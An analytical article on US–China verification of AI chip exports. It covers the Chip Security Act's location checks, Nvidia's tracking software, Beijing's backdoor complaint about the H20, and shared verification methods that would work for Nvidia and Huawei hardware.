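The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A chip-tracking bill, presumably this one, may now go into the annual defence bill with the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so Commerce could choose checks based on signal delay. Manufacturers could add these checks by updating the chips' firmware, the software that controls the hardware. The checks wouldn't work while chips are in crates or warehouses, where they have no power or connection and smugglers can divert them.

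Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is operating in. IST reports that it appears limited to Blackwell chips and that Nvidia says it can't use the software to disable them. The US doesn't license Blackwells for sale to China, so the software can help find smuggled chips but can't monitor H200s sold there legally. Smugglers would have little reason to install it unless it were mandatory. IST's working group sees such checks mainly as a way to help officials focus on chips that stop reporting or appear in the wrong place.

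#### Beijing's complaint about the H20

China treats tracking features as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

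Beijing published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the complaint was convenient because it was trying to steer companies towards Huawei at the time. The underlying concern is still reasonable. A location check needn't give anyone control over a chip, but if an American company can add one through a firmware update, Chinese engineers will ask what else it could add. The Fudan analysis reports the same fears about tampering during the American testing of H200s.

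A treaty that relied on manufacturers' own security features would require each government to accept the other side's assurances about its chips. Washington would be unlikely to accept a Huawei chip in an American data centre on Huawei's assurance that it was safe.

### Two countries, two kinds of hardware

The Chip Security Act can require location checks on Nvidia's chips in Malaysia or China, but not on Ascend chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes. Each chip that Huawei supplies instead of Nvidia therefore puts more of China's compute outside American tracking rules. A treaty would need verification methods that work on both companies' hardware and that both governments trust.

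| Method | Status | What Ascend chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip identities | Exist in Nvidia's chips; no joint inspections | Keys that American inspectors trust |
| Power accounting | Possible with ordinary meters | Reliable data on Ascend power use |
| Detecting training from chip readings | Experiments using Nvidia's counters | Huawei's equivalent readings and a new classifier |
| Checking declared work from current | Experiments | New recordings of each kind of work |
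| Location by signal delay | Field tests; Nvidia software for Blackwell | Trusted keys or fingerprints |
| Limits on links between chips | Proposal | Restrictions on Huawei's large clusters |
| Secure enforcement devices | Proposal | A design that both countries can examine |

Methods that measure a chip from outside are easier for the two governments to share. A power meter works on any chip, and each country's engineers can take the meter apart to check whether it does anything else. Inspectors could choose meters at random from a common batch, dismantle some and install the rest. Arms-control experts have long proposed this procedure for sensitive equipment. But a meter provides less information than the chip's own data would, and inspectors would have to recalibrate it for each new generation of hardware.

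The field test of locating chips by signal delay also suggests a possible compromise, because its identity check didn't depend on Nvidia's keys. The test used timing and physical fingerprints, which Chinese and American engineers could measure for themselves. It covered only Nvidia's chips, though, and the method is designed for operators who cooperate.

Separate supplies also make the first count harder. American regulators can ask Nvidia how many chips it made, but published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. If Huawei made 880,000 H100e, as Epoch AI thinks, and declared 10% fewer, the missing 88,000 would exceed everything at Horinger. China would have more to fear from errors on the American side. Ten per cent of Nvidia's output this year is

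0.10 × 23 million = 2.3 million H100e,

or about half of all the compute that Chinese companies own or rent. American firms sell to many countries, so Chinese inspectors would need to follow chips well beyond the United States.

Both governments could start by testing the verification methods on one civilian data centre each, with no limit on training and no access to model weights. The AI dialogue would be a natural place to arrange this, since Bessent has already proposed exchanging methods for testing models. The trial would also be easier while leading Chinese labs still train on Nvidia's chips, because engineers could try the same tools in both countries before adapting them to Ascend.
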